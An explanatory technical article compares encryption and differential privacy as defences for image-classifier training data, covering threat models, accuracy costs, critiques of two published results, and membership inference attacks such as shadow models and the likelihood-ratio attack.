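# Differential privacy and encryption as defences for machine-learning training data: threat models and accuracy costs

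## What do differential privacy and encryption each promise?

Much of the data useful for training machine-learning models is private, such as medical scans, faces and bank records. Encryption and differential privacy (DP) protect this data at different stages of its use. Encryption transforms data so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. DP is a property of a calculation that requires any given result to be nearly as likely with one person's record as without it. Designers achieve this by adding random noise. Cryptographers have had a precise definition of secure encryption since 1982, and DP dates from 2006.

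### A private image from disk to model

A hospital might want to use many thousands of chest X-rays to train a program that recognises an enlarged heart. Each X-ray is stored as a file containing the brightness of every pixel and a label giving the diagnosis. While the file is on a disk, a thief or an intruder on the server can copy it. During training, the hospital or a cloud company it pays loads the file into memory, where whoever runs the machine may be able to look at it. The hospital can delete the file after training, but the model that the X-ray helped to shape remains.

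The finished program is a classifier, meaning a model that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For images it is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is a search for weights that give the right labels. A loss function measures how wrong the network's current output is on one image, and the gradient of that loss is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Moving each weight a little way against its gradient makes the loss fall:

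θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for a small constant (the learning rate), and ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) for the gradient of the loss on image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The sum runs over B images. Using the whole collection at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a new small random batch for each step. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the usual batch size as 10 to 1,000 examples.

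The X-ray contributes one term to that sum each time a batch includes it. Much of its effect on the weights is shared with other X-rays of enlarged hearts, and the hospital wants the model to learn that shared part. The rest is specific to this X-ray, and SGD does not filter it out. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, an introduction for practitioners, gives the example of an imaginary patient, Jane Smith, whose doctors want the weights to encode that smokers are more prone to heart disease, but not that Jane Smith has it. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, can include some of its training examples in the model itself. With a neural network, an attacker has to infer information about the training data from the weights or the model's answers, using methods that later sections describe.

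Developers judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images not used in training. A model that gets 40 out of 50 right has an accuracy of 80%. A useless model can still have high accuracy when one class is much more common than the others. In Google's example, a city has 25 snowy days in a century, so a program that always predicts "no snow" is right 99.93% of the time.

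High test accuracy is also no evidence of privacy, although people often assume that a model which does well on new images must have learned general patterns instead of memorising old ones. As the same introduction for practitioners points out, accuracy is an average over many images, while privacy has to hold for every person, including outliers. A model can be right about nearly all hearts and still carry a clear trace of a patient whose X-ray is unlike any other.

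### Why researchers test on digits and frogs

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from two public collections of very small images, which researchers treat as if they were secret. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. The digits were written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. Classifying them is easy by modern standards. A simple linear classifier misclassifies 12% of the test digits, and LeNet-5, a neural network from 1998, misclassifies under 1%.

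CIFAR-10 is harder. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 1,000 test images, so random guessing scores 10%. An early network got 18% of the test images wrong, or 11% when it was also trained on altered copies of the images. On both collections, one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images, so a defence that lowers accuracy by two or three points means 200 or 300 more errors.

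MNIST's handwritten digits are hardly sensitive, and none of CIFAR-10's ten classes is of people. Researchers use these datasets because they are convenient and make results easy to compare. LeCun and colleagues recommend MNIST to people who want real-world data with little preparation. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10 was made in 2009 for evaluating generative models and is now a widely used benchmark for classification. The images in both datasets are small, which matters a great deal when a defence slows every calculation. The scores of unprotected networks on them are also well known, so the accuracy lost to protection is easy to see.

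It is less clear that the results carry over to X-rays. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, take up this concern from an earlier critique by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini. Medical images look unlike the frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10, so a technique that improves accuracy there may not help with retinal scans. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend two medical benchmarks, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and EyePACS (photographs of the retina). They keep CIFAR-10 for models trained from scratch, to measure how far private training lags behind ordinary training.

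### The promise of encryption

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes encryption as using an algorithm and a key to change plaintext, the readable data, into ciphertext, which conceals the data's meaning. Decryption reverses the change. The algorithm can be public because secrecy depends only on the decryption key. AES-GCM, a common choice for files on a disk, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

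A ciphertext should hide partial information about the plaintext, as well as prevent anyone without the key from recovering the whole. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, showed that preventing full recovery alone is too weak a requirement. They compared it to covering one's face with a handkerchief. A stranger can't identify the wearer but can still see their height and hair colour, and the wearer's mother still recognises them. Similarly, encrypting an X-ray would do little to protect the patient if it hid the picture but revealed the diagnosis.

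Goldwasser and Micali's own requirement covers every yes-or-no fact about the plaintext that is easy to compute from it. Suppose 70% of a hospital's X-rays show a normal heart. An outsider who always guesses "normal" will be right 70% of the time. The encryption is secure if seeing the ciphertext does not let the outsider beat 70% by more than a negligible amount, and if the same holds for every other such fact. To meet this standard, Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts. Without this randomness, anyone able to run the encryption could encrypt a suspected X-ray and check whether the result matched a stolen ciphertext.

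This promise is conditional, because Goldwasser and Micali proved their scheme secure on the assumption that no feasible computer can tell which numbers are squares modulo the product of two large primes. An adversary with unlimited computing power could break the scheme, so "learns nothing" means "can compute nothing useful in any realistic time".

### The promise of differential privacy

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes DP as a promise from the data holder to each person in the data that taking part in a study will not affect them, whatever other information is or becomes available. The promise covers other information because earlier attempts to anonymise data had repeatedly failed to account for it. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recall that researchers identified the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymised"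 medical records by matching them against the public voter roll. A data holder cannot know what other lists an attacker has, so DP makes no assumption about them.

The formal definition compares two datasets, X and X′, which differ in a single record. In this setting X′ could be the hospital's collection with our X-ray taken out. M is the training procedure, including its random choices, and S is any set of possible outcomes. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

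Pr[M(X) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) in S] + δ

Including one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times what it would be without that record, plus δ. The definition is symmetric, so the same bound applies to removing a record. For example, let S be the outcome "the finished model is more than 99% confident that this X-ray shows an enlarged heart", and suppose S occurs in 10% of training runs that leave the X-ray out. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, S can occur in at most about 27% of runs that include it. With ε = 8, the bound offers practically no protection, because the probability could rise from 10% to near certainty. Mokhtari and colleagues propose ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8 as standard settings for comparing methods, which span the usual range in the field.

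The allowance δ needs to be very small. A program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0, and with n records it would expose nδ people on average. Setting δ = 1/n would therefore permit an average of one complete exposure per run. Mokhtari and colleagues use the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n, which is 10⁻⁵ for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This leaves little margin, since the program above would still expose an average of 0.6 MNIST images per run. But the noise used in private training does not fail all at once in this way, and Mokhtari and colleagues note that δ can often change greatly with little effect on ε.

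Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, illustrates the definition. A researcher asks people whether they have an embarrassing condition. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, the person tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the condition says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. Changing one person's true answer therefore changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. An onlooker who thought it 50% likely that a neighbour had the condition should raise that estimate to 75% on hearing "yes", but can't be certain, because the coin may have determined the answer.

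The researcher still learns about the group. If 300 out of 1,000 people have the condition, about 225 of them and 175 of the other 700 will say "yes", or 40% of everyone. The researcher subtracts the 25 percentage points expected from chance alone and doubles the result to get 30%. The coins give this estimate a typical error of 2.7 percentage points. With 100,000 people the error shrinks to about 0.3 points, which is why DP works better on large datasets.

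Weighting the coin changes ε. In the general version, each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false answer otherwise.

| ε | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Chance that a reply is true | Typical error in the estimate, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 32 percentage points |
| 1.1 | 3 | 75% | 2.7 percentage points |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 0.7 percentage points |
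| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.06 percentage points |

In a randomised-response survey, ε = 0.1 adds so much noise that the results are of little use, and ε = 8 hides almost nothing about each person's answer. A model trained at ε = 8 may leak much less, because ε only limits the worst-case leakage, and randomised response reaches that limit. Researchers have to measure experimentally how far below the limit real models fall.

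In a survey of this kind, people add the noise themselves and don't have to trust anyone. In training, a server that holds the true data usually adds the noise. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), which introduced DP, assumed a trusted server of this kind that adds noise to its answers. DP-SGD, the standard method for neural networks, works on the real images and adds noise to the gradients. This gives far better accuracy for the same ε than having people add the noise themselves, but the server can see everything.

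Two rules make the guarantee practical. The first is post-processing, which Mokhtari and colleagues explain means that no later computation from a private result can weaken the guarantee, so the hospital can publish the model and answer any number of questions with it. The second is composition, which means that the privacy losses from separate releases add up, so one model at ε = 1 and a second at ε = 2, trained on the same X-rays, have a combined ε of at most 3. This is why people call (ε, δ) a privacy budget.

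The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Differentially private training usually protects single examples, but a person may have several. CheXpert, for instance, holds 224,316 X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each. For a patient with three X-rays, a guarantee of ε = 1 per image weakens to ε = 3, and the factor of 2.7 becomes 20. A hospital that wants to give patients a guarantee has to treat all of a patient's images as one record, which makes it harder to train an accurate model.

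### Who can read the data, and what the result gives away

Encryption controls who can read the data, while differential privacy limits how much a released result reveals about any one person in the data. Dwork explains why the cryptographers' definition of security could not simply be used for both purposes. An encrypted message has an intended recipient, who should learn everything, and an eavesdropper, who should learn nothing. When a hospital publishes a model, the recipient and the possible attacker are the same party, so a model that revealed nothing to the attacker would be perfectly private but useless to a doctor.

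So DP has to allow general conclusions, including unwelcome ones. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may rise. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of the smoker's privacy, because the finding and the premium would have been the same if the smoker had not taken part. Similarly, a private model may correctly predict a patient's illness from a new X-ray. DP restricts only the extra information about the patient that the model gains from having their data in the training set.

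Perfect control over access does not remove that extra knowledge. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait, although nobody has seen his record. Likewise, if the hospital keeps its X-rays encrypted and decrypts them for training, it gets the same model as it would from unencrypted files, with the same traces of the same patients. Training on data that stay encrypted throughout, or inside protected hardware, hides the X-rays from the machine's operator but does not by itself remove those traces from the model.

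DP, by contrast, protects only what the hospital releases. Unlike ordinary encryption, its guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't cover the stored data. According to a presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, DP "doesn't necessarily protect data at rest" if someone hacks the server. A hospital could train at ε = 0.1, publish a model that reveals almost nothing about anyone, and still lose every X-ray to a thief who copies the disk.

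## Which attackers does each defence stop?

Security researchers judge a defence against a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can see or do, and what they want. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers by their access. Some can read the training data or add to it. Others have access only to the finished model. They may know its internals, such as the weights (white-box access), or may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs (black-box access).

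Most of the dangers to the hospital's X-rays come from six kinds of attacker. The first is a thief who copies the stored files. The second is a curious cloud operator who runs the training for the hospital and looks at whatever passes through its machines. The third is a partner, such as another hospital, that contributes X-rays to a joint model and wants to learn about the first hospital's patients. The fourth is a user who can only query the finished model. The fifth has the model's weights, perhaps because the hospital published them, and the sixth steals the encryption keys.

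The table assumes that the hospital releases the finished model, and that the server doing the training adds the DP noise.

| Attacker | Storage encryption | Encrypted training (HE or MPC) | DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of the stored files | Stops the thief while the key is safe | Covers only the encrypted copies made for training | No help |
| Cloud operator during training | No help, because training needs decrypted files | Stops the operator, if the servers do not collude | No help |
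| Partner who contributes data | Hides the other hospital's files until someone decrypts them | Hides the X-rays, but not what the model reveals | Limits what the model reveals |
| User who can only query | No help | No help | Limits what the answers reveal |
| Holder of the weights | No help | No help | Limits what the weights reveal |
| Thief of the keys | Fails | HE fails; with MPC the thief must break into several servers | The model's guarantee survives, but the files are readable |

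### The disk, the server and the keys

A thief who copies files encrypted with AES-GCM but does not have the key learns almost nothing. However, the standard definition of secure encryption lets an attacker see the length of the plaintext (Lindell, 2017, *How To Simulate It*), so a thief who copies encrypted X-rays may be able to tell how many there are and how large they are.

AES encryption protects the X-rays only until training begins. A network multiplies and adds pixel values, and AES ciphertext has no usable arithmetic relation to the pixels it hides. A model given ciphertext could not produce a useful answer, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) attributes this to the definition of secure encryption. The hospital therefore has to decrypt the X-rays before training, and a cloud operator who inspects the machine's memory can then see them.

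Encrypted training closes this gap. With HE, the operator computes on ciphertexts and never holds the key. With MPC, the hospital splits every pixel value into random-looking shares and sends each share to a different server. *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) describes this arrangement as secure if no two of the computing parties collude. A hospital that rented all its servers from one cloud company would therefore gain little, since the company could put the shares back together.

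*Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) illustrates collusion with several hospitals that want the total of their patient counts. The first hospital adds a secret random number to its count and passes the result on. Each of the others adds its own count and passes on the new sum, and at the end the first hospital subtracts its random number. No hospital acting alone learns another's count. But if the second and fourth hospitals follow the protocol exactly and then share the sums they saw, they can find the third hospital's count by subtracting what it received from what it sent.

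A curious operator fits what cryptographers call a "semi-honest" party, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. Protecting against a malicious operator, who also sends false messages, requires extra checks that take more time and communication. CrypTen, Meta's software for MPC, protects by default against one semi-honest party, according to *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026).

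A trusted execution environment (TEE) is another defence against the same operator. It decrypts the X-rays inside a protected part of the processor, so the hospital has to trust the hardware and its makers. Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* notes that known techniques cannot fully fix some of the flaws.

An attacker who steals a storage encryption key can decrypt all the files encrypted with it, including copies taken earlier. Changing the key afterwards protects only files encrypted from then on. A stolen HE key is just as damaging, although the hospital can keep that key away from the cloud. Secret-shared data have no single key to steal. DP has no key either, so key theft does not weaken the guarantee on a published model. However, DP's random noise must stay secret, because anyone who learned its exact values could subtract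 it.

### Why encrypted training does not make the model private

MPC guarantees correctness (the output is right) and privacy (nobody learns anything beyond the output), according to *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026). In training, the output is the model, so the privacy guarantee does not cover what someone can learn about the training data from the model.

Cryptographers prove this kind of privacy by simulation. They compare the real situation with an imaginary one that is safe by construction, and show that the attacker cannot tell the two apart. Lindell introduces the idea with ordinary encryption. Suppose an attacker claims to learn something from the ciphertext of an X-ray, and we replace that ciphertext with an encryption of zeros of the same length. If the encryption is good, the attacker cannot tell the difference and must do about equally well with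 the zeros. The zeros contain nothing about the patient, so the attacker learned nothing from the real ciphertext either.

For joint training, imagine that two hospitals, North and South, hand their X-rays to a perfectly trustworthy outsider. The outsider trains the model, gives both hospitals a copy and forgets everything else. In reality no such outsider exists, and the hospitals exchange messages under an MPC protocol. Let X_N be North's own X-rays, θ the weights of the finished model, and V everything North sees during the protocol. The protocol is secure against a semi-honest North if there is an efficient program Sim, the simulator, for which

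Sim(X_N, θ) ≈ V

The sign ≈ means no feasible test can tell the two sides apart. Sim can produce a convincing record of the whole exchange without access to South's X-rays. The full definition also requires this fake record to fit both hospitals' outputs.

Suppose North has an attack that uses V and θ to learn something about one of South's patients. North could run the same attack with Sim(X_N, θ) instead of V. The success rate would be practically the same, because otherwise the attack could be used to distinguish V from Sim(X_N, θ). So the messages add practically nothing to what North could already work out from its own X-rays and the model.

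Encrypted training adds no leak of its own, but it does not protect against attacks that need only θ. One such attack is membership inference, which decides whether a given image was in the training data. The protocol delivers the same model that ordinary training on the pooled X-rays would have produced, so the attack succeeds exactly as often as it would without encryption.

In an example from Lindell and Pinkas, two people use a secure protocol to compute their average salary, and it reveals nothing else. If one earns 40,000 and the average is 50,000, that person can work out that the other earns 60,000. Lindell and Pinkas write that secure computation deals with how to compute a function, not with whether anyone should compute it.

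People who build these systems say the same. Keller and Sun note on a slide about their work that it does not address model inference attacks. On the forum of Zama, which makes HE software, a user asked whether its privacy techniques could be combined with others that protect the training set. The reply was that data which leaked into the model's parameters during training remain at risk under HE, and that membership inference needs separate treatment, for instance with DP. Trieu and colleagues point out that once the user can read a prediction, it contains the same information as one from an unprotected model.

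Rounding makes the weights from MPC training differ slightly from those of ordinary training. MPC is much faster with whole numbers than with ordinary decimals, so Keller and Sun store a number x as the integer nearest to x · 2^f. With f = 16, the smallest step is about 0.000015. They round each product back to this precision, and their faster method rounds up or down at random, with the probability of rounding up proportional to the remainder. On MNIST, the accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary training.

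Kowalski, Famili and Lao found that quantised networks, which store their weights at reduced precision, are less likely to leak their training data to membership inference. However, they studied quantisation as a way of compressing networks, and their result is a tendency seen in experiments rather than a bound like ε. It would be unwise to count on a similar benefit from MPC's much finer rounding.

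The hospitals can keep the model encrypted and reveal only its answers, so that θ is never released. They can also agree on a different output, such as a model trained with DP. In either case, the simulation argument applies to the new output, and the leak is whatever can be inferred from the answers or the noisy model.

### A partner who chooses the data

Lindell and Pinkas observe that in the imaginary world with the trustworthy outsider, a dishonest party can only choose what it sends in. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that a partner can exploit this choice by planting images that make the finished model reveal more about other people's images.

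Their simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a majority vote among the most similar training images. Suppose it uses three neighbours, and North wants to know whether South's data include a particular X-ray, correctly labelled "enlarged". North contributes two copies of the X-ray, one labelled "enlarged" and the other "normal", and a very slightly different image labelled "normal". North then queries the classifier with the X-ray. If South has it, the three nearest images are the original and the two copies, and "enlarged" wins by two votes to one. If South does not have it, the slightly different image takes the third place and "normal" wins. Provided that no other training image is as close, this single query reveals whether South has the X-ray.

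The planted data have to make the target X-ray's presence affect the model as much as possible. Adding many correct copies would make it harder to tell whether South had contributed the X-ray, because the model would recognise it either way.

The attack also works well on neural networks, although they have no such clean tie-break. Tramèr and colleagues added 8 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, which raised the share of targeted members the attack caught from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1% (one non-member in a thousand wrongly flagged). In a separate test, a partner supplied up to half the data and targeted all the other images at once, and the error rate of membership inference fell by a factor of eight.

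The partner runs the protocol honestly and takes the output it is entitled to, so the attack doesn't break the cryptography. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the relevance of MPC's guarantees when partners can choose their data freely. DP limits this attack because its definition covers every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has partly written. If North plants images and the two datasets being compared differ only in South's X-ray, the bound of e^ε still holds.

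### Differential privacy leaves the files as they were

In the central model of DP, which is the usual arrangement, a trusted server adds the noise. Unless the hospital also uses encrypted training, the server calculates gradients from readable images, so whoever runs it can see every X-ray, whatever the value of ε.

The definition also shows why DP cannot cover the theft. It bounds the probability of outcomes, and for a published model the outcome is θ. A thief who copies the database sees θ and the dataset X together. Let S be the outcome "the stolen files include Jane Smith's X-ray". This has probability 1 if the hospital holds her X-ray and 0 if it does not, so the definition would require

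1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

and only δ = 1, which promises nothing, satisfies that. The size of ε makes no difference. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary of NIST's guidelines on DP, accordingly passes on the advice to protect raw data with encryption and access controls.

For a published model, DP gives the same bound against a user who queries the model and an attacker who holds its weights. The holder of the weights can run the model and learn anything the user can, but the bound on θ also covers anything computed from θ (the post-processing property), so neither attacker can exceed it. The guarantee concerns the training records, but as Trieu and colleagues point out, DP does not by itself stop a user from collecting the model's answers and using them to train a copy.

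Local DP adds noise before the data reaches the server, as randomised response does, so the server never receives a true record. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) treats central and local DP as different assumptions about trust and control over raw data. Under local DP, the DP guarantee holds against both a thief who takes the server's database and a curious operator, because each sees only noisy records. The original record on each person's device remains exposed.

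The coin flips make the estimate less accurate. In the survey of 1,000 people at ε = 1.1, its typical error was 27 people. A trusted server with the true answers could give the same guarantee with a typical error of √2/ε, or about 1.3 people, by adding one random number to the total.

Randomised response works much worse on images, because each image contains many values. Suppose the owner of an MNIST digit reduces its 784 pixels to black or white and applies randomised response to each, with a total budget of ε = 8. Under simple composition, each pixel gets an ε of about 0.01 and keeps its true colour with probability 50.3%, so the resulting image is almost random noise. Better local methods exist, but the example shows why researchers who train image classifiers with DP mostly accept a trusted server, which must itself be protected.

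### A test that combined AES with differential privacy

Encrypting the files and training with DP stop different attackers, so it makes sense to do both. *An Integrated Approach of Differential Privacy Using Cryptographic Systems* (Chitra, Prasad and Suresh, INCOFT 2025) proposes such a combination, using AES-GCM for the data and two DP methods, DP-SGD and PATE, for training. In PATE, a "student" model learns from labels chosen by a noisy vote among separate "teacher" models.

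| Method | Accuracy without privacy | With DP | "After decryption" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | 100% | 97.15% | 0% |
| DP-SGD | 100% | 97.30% | 0% |

The last column cannot be the effect of encryption on accuracy. Decryption with the right key returns the original file bit for bit:

Dec(Enc(X)) = X, so Train(Dec(Enc(X))) = Train(X)

Storage encryption adds some computing time but does not reduce accuracy, because the trained model is the same as it would be without encryption, apart from the usual randomness of training.

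Chitra and colleagues attribute the 0% accuracy to the encrypted data being impossible to interpret without the original key. That explanation applies to images that nobody has decrypted, and it does not fit the score well either. AES-GCM checks a tag on each ciphertext and rejects a wrong key, so a failed decryption would leave no images to classify. If the network had somehow received random noise, it should still have guessed about one digit in ten correctly, or 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. A score of 0% suggests a programming error or a test on very few images.

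Chitra and colleagues write that they encrypt the data before training and decrypt them afterwards for evaluation, but neither DP-SGD nor PATE can learn from AES ciphertext. The models that scored 97% must therefore have been trained on unencrypted images, which a cloud operator could have viewed.

The DP figures are plausible for MNIST, but they are of little use for judging privacy because the paper gives no ε. Adding noise does not by itself ensure useful privacy. When Trieu and colleagues trained a network on sensor readings by DP-SGD with very little noise, ε was between 10,000 and 100,000, too high to guarantee anything of practical value. The unprotected score of 100% is also doubtful, because a good network normally misses a few test digits. The score may come from the training images. The abstract mentions CIFAR, but all the results are for MNIST.

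### What the Bielefeld comparison measured

In *Trade-offs Between Privacy and Performance in Encrypted Datasets using Machine Learning Models*, Sanaullah, Attaullah and Jungeblut (2024) applied three "encryption techniques" to MNIST images and trained the same kind of small network directly on each altered version.

| Images | Test accuracy | CPU time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.25% | 85.50 s | 306,140 KB |
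| XOR | 96.70% | 76.61 s | 156 KB |
| Substitution cipher | 11.35% | 75.92 s | 30,744 KB |
| "Homomorphic" | 98.02% | 75.92 s | 30,744 KB |

XOR compares the bits of a pixel with those of a key and writes 1 wherever they differ. Sanaullah and colleagues use one integer key for the pixels. With a key of 170, every black pixel (0) becomes 170 and every white pixel (255) becomes 85, so anyone can still recognise the digit, which appears in dark grey on a lighter grey background. The corner of an MNIST image is almost always black, and XORing 0 with the key returns the key, so an attacker can usually read the key from the encrypted corner pixel.

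By Goldwasser and Micali's standard, an encrypted image should not help anyone guess which digit it shows, so a network that correctly classifies 96.70% of the encrypted digits has broken the encryption. Lindell and Pinkas warn more generally against assuming that any deterministic scheme keeps data private.

The substitution cipher adds a constant to each pixel and wraps around at the maximum. The network's accuracy with this cipher was 11.35%, exactly what it would score by answering "1" every time, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. The reported pixel statistics suggest why the network learned nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the altered pixels have a mean of 0.1966 and a variance of only 0.0000014825. Taking test images already scaled to that range, adding 50, and dividing by 255 a second time gives the same values. If that is what happened, the images were almost blank,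 and the low accuracy reflects a scaling error rather than the strength of the cipher.

For the "homomorphic" version, Sanaullah and colleagues mention only a predefined key and arithmetic on the pixel values. The pixels in this version have a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 0.09, close to ordinary MNIST digits (about 0.13 and 0.10). Properly encrypted pixels would look like random numbers, with a mean near 0.5. The 76-second training time also suggests that this was not real homomorphic encryption. Keller and Sun cite a network trained on MNIST under real homomorphic encryption that took 8 days, about 9,000 times as long, to reach 98.6% accuracy. Nandakumar (2019), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data*, also used real homomorphic encryption and reached 96% with a simplified network.

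The time and memory figures do not support a comparison of the schemes either. The last two rows agree to the hundredth of a second and to the kilobyte, which is unlikely for separate runs. MNIST's training images alone take about 47,000 KB at one byte per pixel, so 156 KB cannot be the total memory used. Sanaullah and colleagues also say they examine robustness against adversarial attacks, but they report no attack on any of the three schemes. Their accuracy column measures how accurately a network classifies images whose grey levels have been changed in a fixed way.

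## How does an attacker tell whether an image was in the training data?

Researchers measure how much a finished model leaks by attacking it. They most often use membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular image was in the training data. The attacker must already have the image and its correct label. The fact that the hospital trained on a particular X-ray can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

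The attacks in this section need only black-box access to a model that returns a probability for each class. The model's confidence is the probability p it assigns to the correct label, and the usual loss is −ln p. A confidence of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and 27% gives 1.3.

### Why training leaves a trace

SGD directly lowers the loss on the training images, but it lowers the loss on other images only as far as they resemble the training images. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose average loss was 0.0032 on its training images and 0.2272 on test images, 71 times as high. A model that fits its training data better than new data is overfitted. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) showed that overfitting is enough to make membership inference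 possible, but the attack can also work without it.

Unusual images are the easiest to identify as training data. A typical X-ray of an enlarged heart resembles hundreds of others, so the model would classify it correctly even if it hadn't trained on it. But if an X-ray shows a rare deformity or has the wrong label, the model can learn its label only by training on that X-ray.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) added 1,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 and trained many networks with and without each one. Including an ordinary CIFAR-10 image hardly changed the networks' outputs. The outputs changed more for photographs of the same ten classes from another collection, and most for CIFAR-10 images with random labels.

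Some of this memorisation is useful. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also training images that noticeably improve their accuracy on similar-looking test images. A network prevented from memorising images of a rare kind of heart may therefore misclassify images from other patients with that kind of heart.

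### A threshold on the loss

The simplest attack, from Yeom and colleagues, flags an image as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained on 25,000 images and had 92% test accuracy, with another 25,000 images as non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time.

However, the attack could not reliably identify members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. A network fits nearly all its training images, so a high loss is good evidence that an image was not among them. A low loss is weak evidence of membership, because many images are easy to classify whether or not the network has trained on them.

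### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose that two attackers each test 10,000 patients whose X-rays the hospital used and 10,000 whose X-rays it did not use.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 101 | 1 | 50.5% | 99% |
| Second attacker | 5,050 | 4,950 | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Both attackers are barely more accurate than a coin toss, but the first has identified 101 patients with near certainty, while the second has learned almost nothing about anyone. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it averages the few badly exposed patients with the many who are not, and counts a missed member and a false alarm equally.

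Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The first attacker has a true positive rate of 1.01% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 100 times the rate for random guessing. The loss threshold is right 60% of the time, but its true positive rate is 0.0% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. In *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?*, Moshruba, Alouani and Parsa report an AUC of 0.82 for an attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. This is well above the 0.5 of random guessing, but AUC, like accuracy, is an average, so it does not show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

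### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues found a way for an attacker to learn how a model treats its training images without knowing which images the hospital used. The attacker collects images similar to the hospital's and trains "shadow models" on them, imitating the hospital's training as closely as possible. The attacker knows which images these models were trained on, so they can study how the models treat those images and look for the same behaviour in the hospital's model.

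Next, the attacker queries each shadow model with its own training images and an equal number of other images, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then trains a second set of classifiers, one for each class, to tell "in" from "out" using these labelled outputs. Finally, the attacker queries the hospital's model with the X-ray and passes the model's output to the classifier for that X-ray's class.

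With 100 shadow models, the attack found almost all the training images of networks trained on CIFAR-10, and typically 71–78% of the images it flagged were members of the training set. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were heavily overfitted. They had trained on at most 15,000 images, and the one with the most training data had a test accuracy of only 60%. The attack also raised many false alarms. If members and non-members were equally common in the test, finding nearly all members with 71% of flags correct means flagging about 41% of non-members.

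When Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on a better network, its true positive rate was only 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack is weak because it applies the same rule to every image in a class, however easy or hard the image is.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues use shadow models to estimate, for each image, how confident a model would be with and without that image in its training data. They use the same 256 networks for every image, training each network on a random half of the data so that 128 networks have seen any given image and 128 have not.

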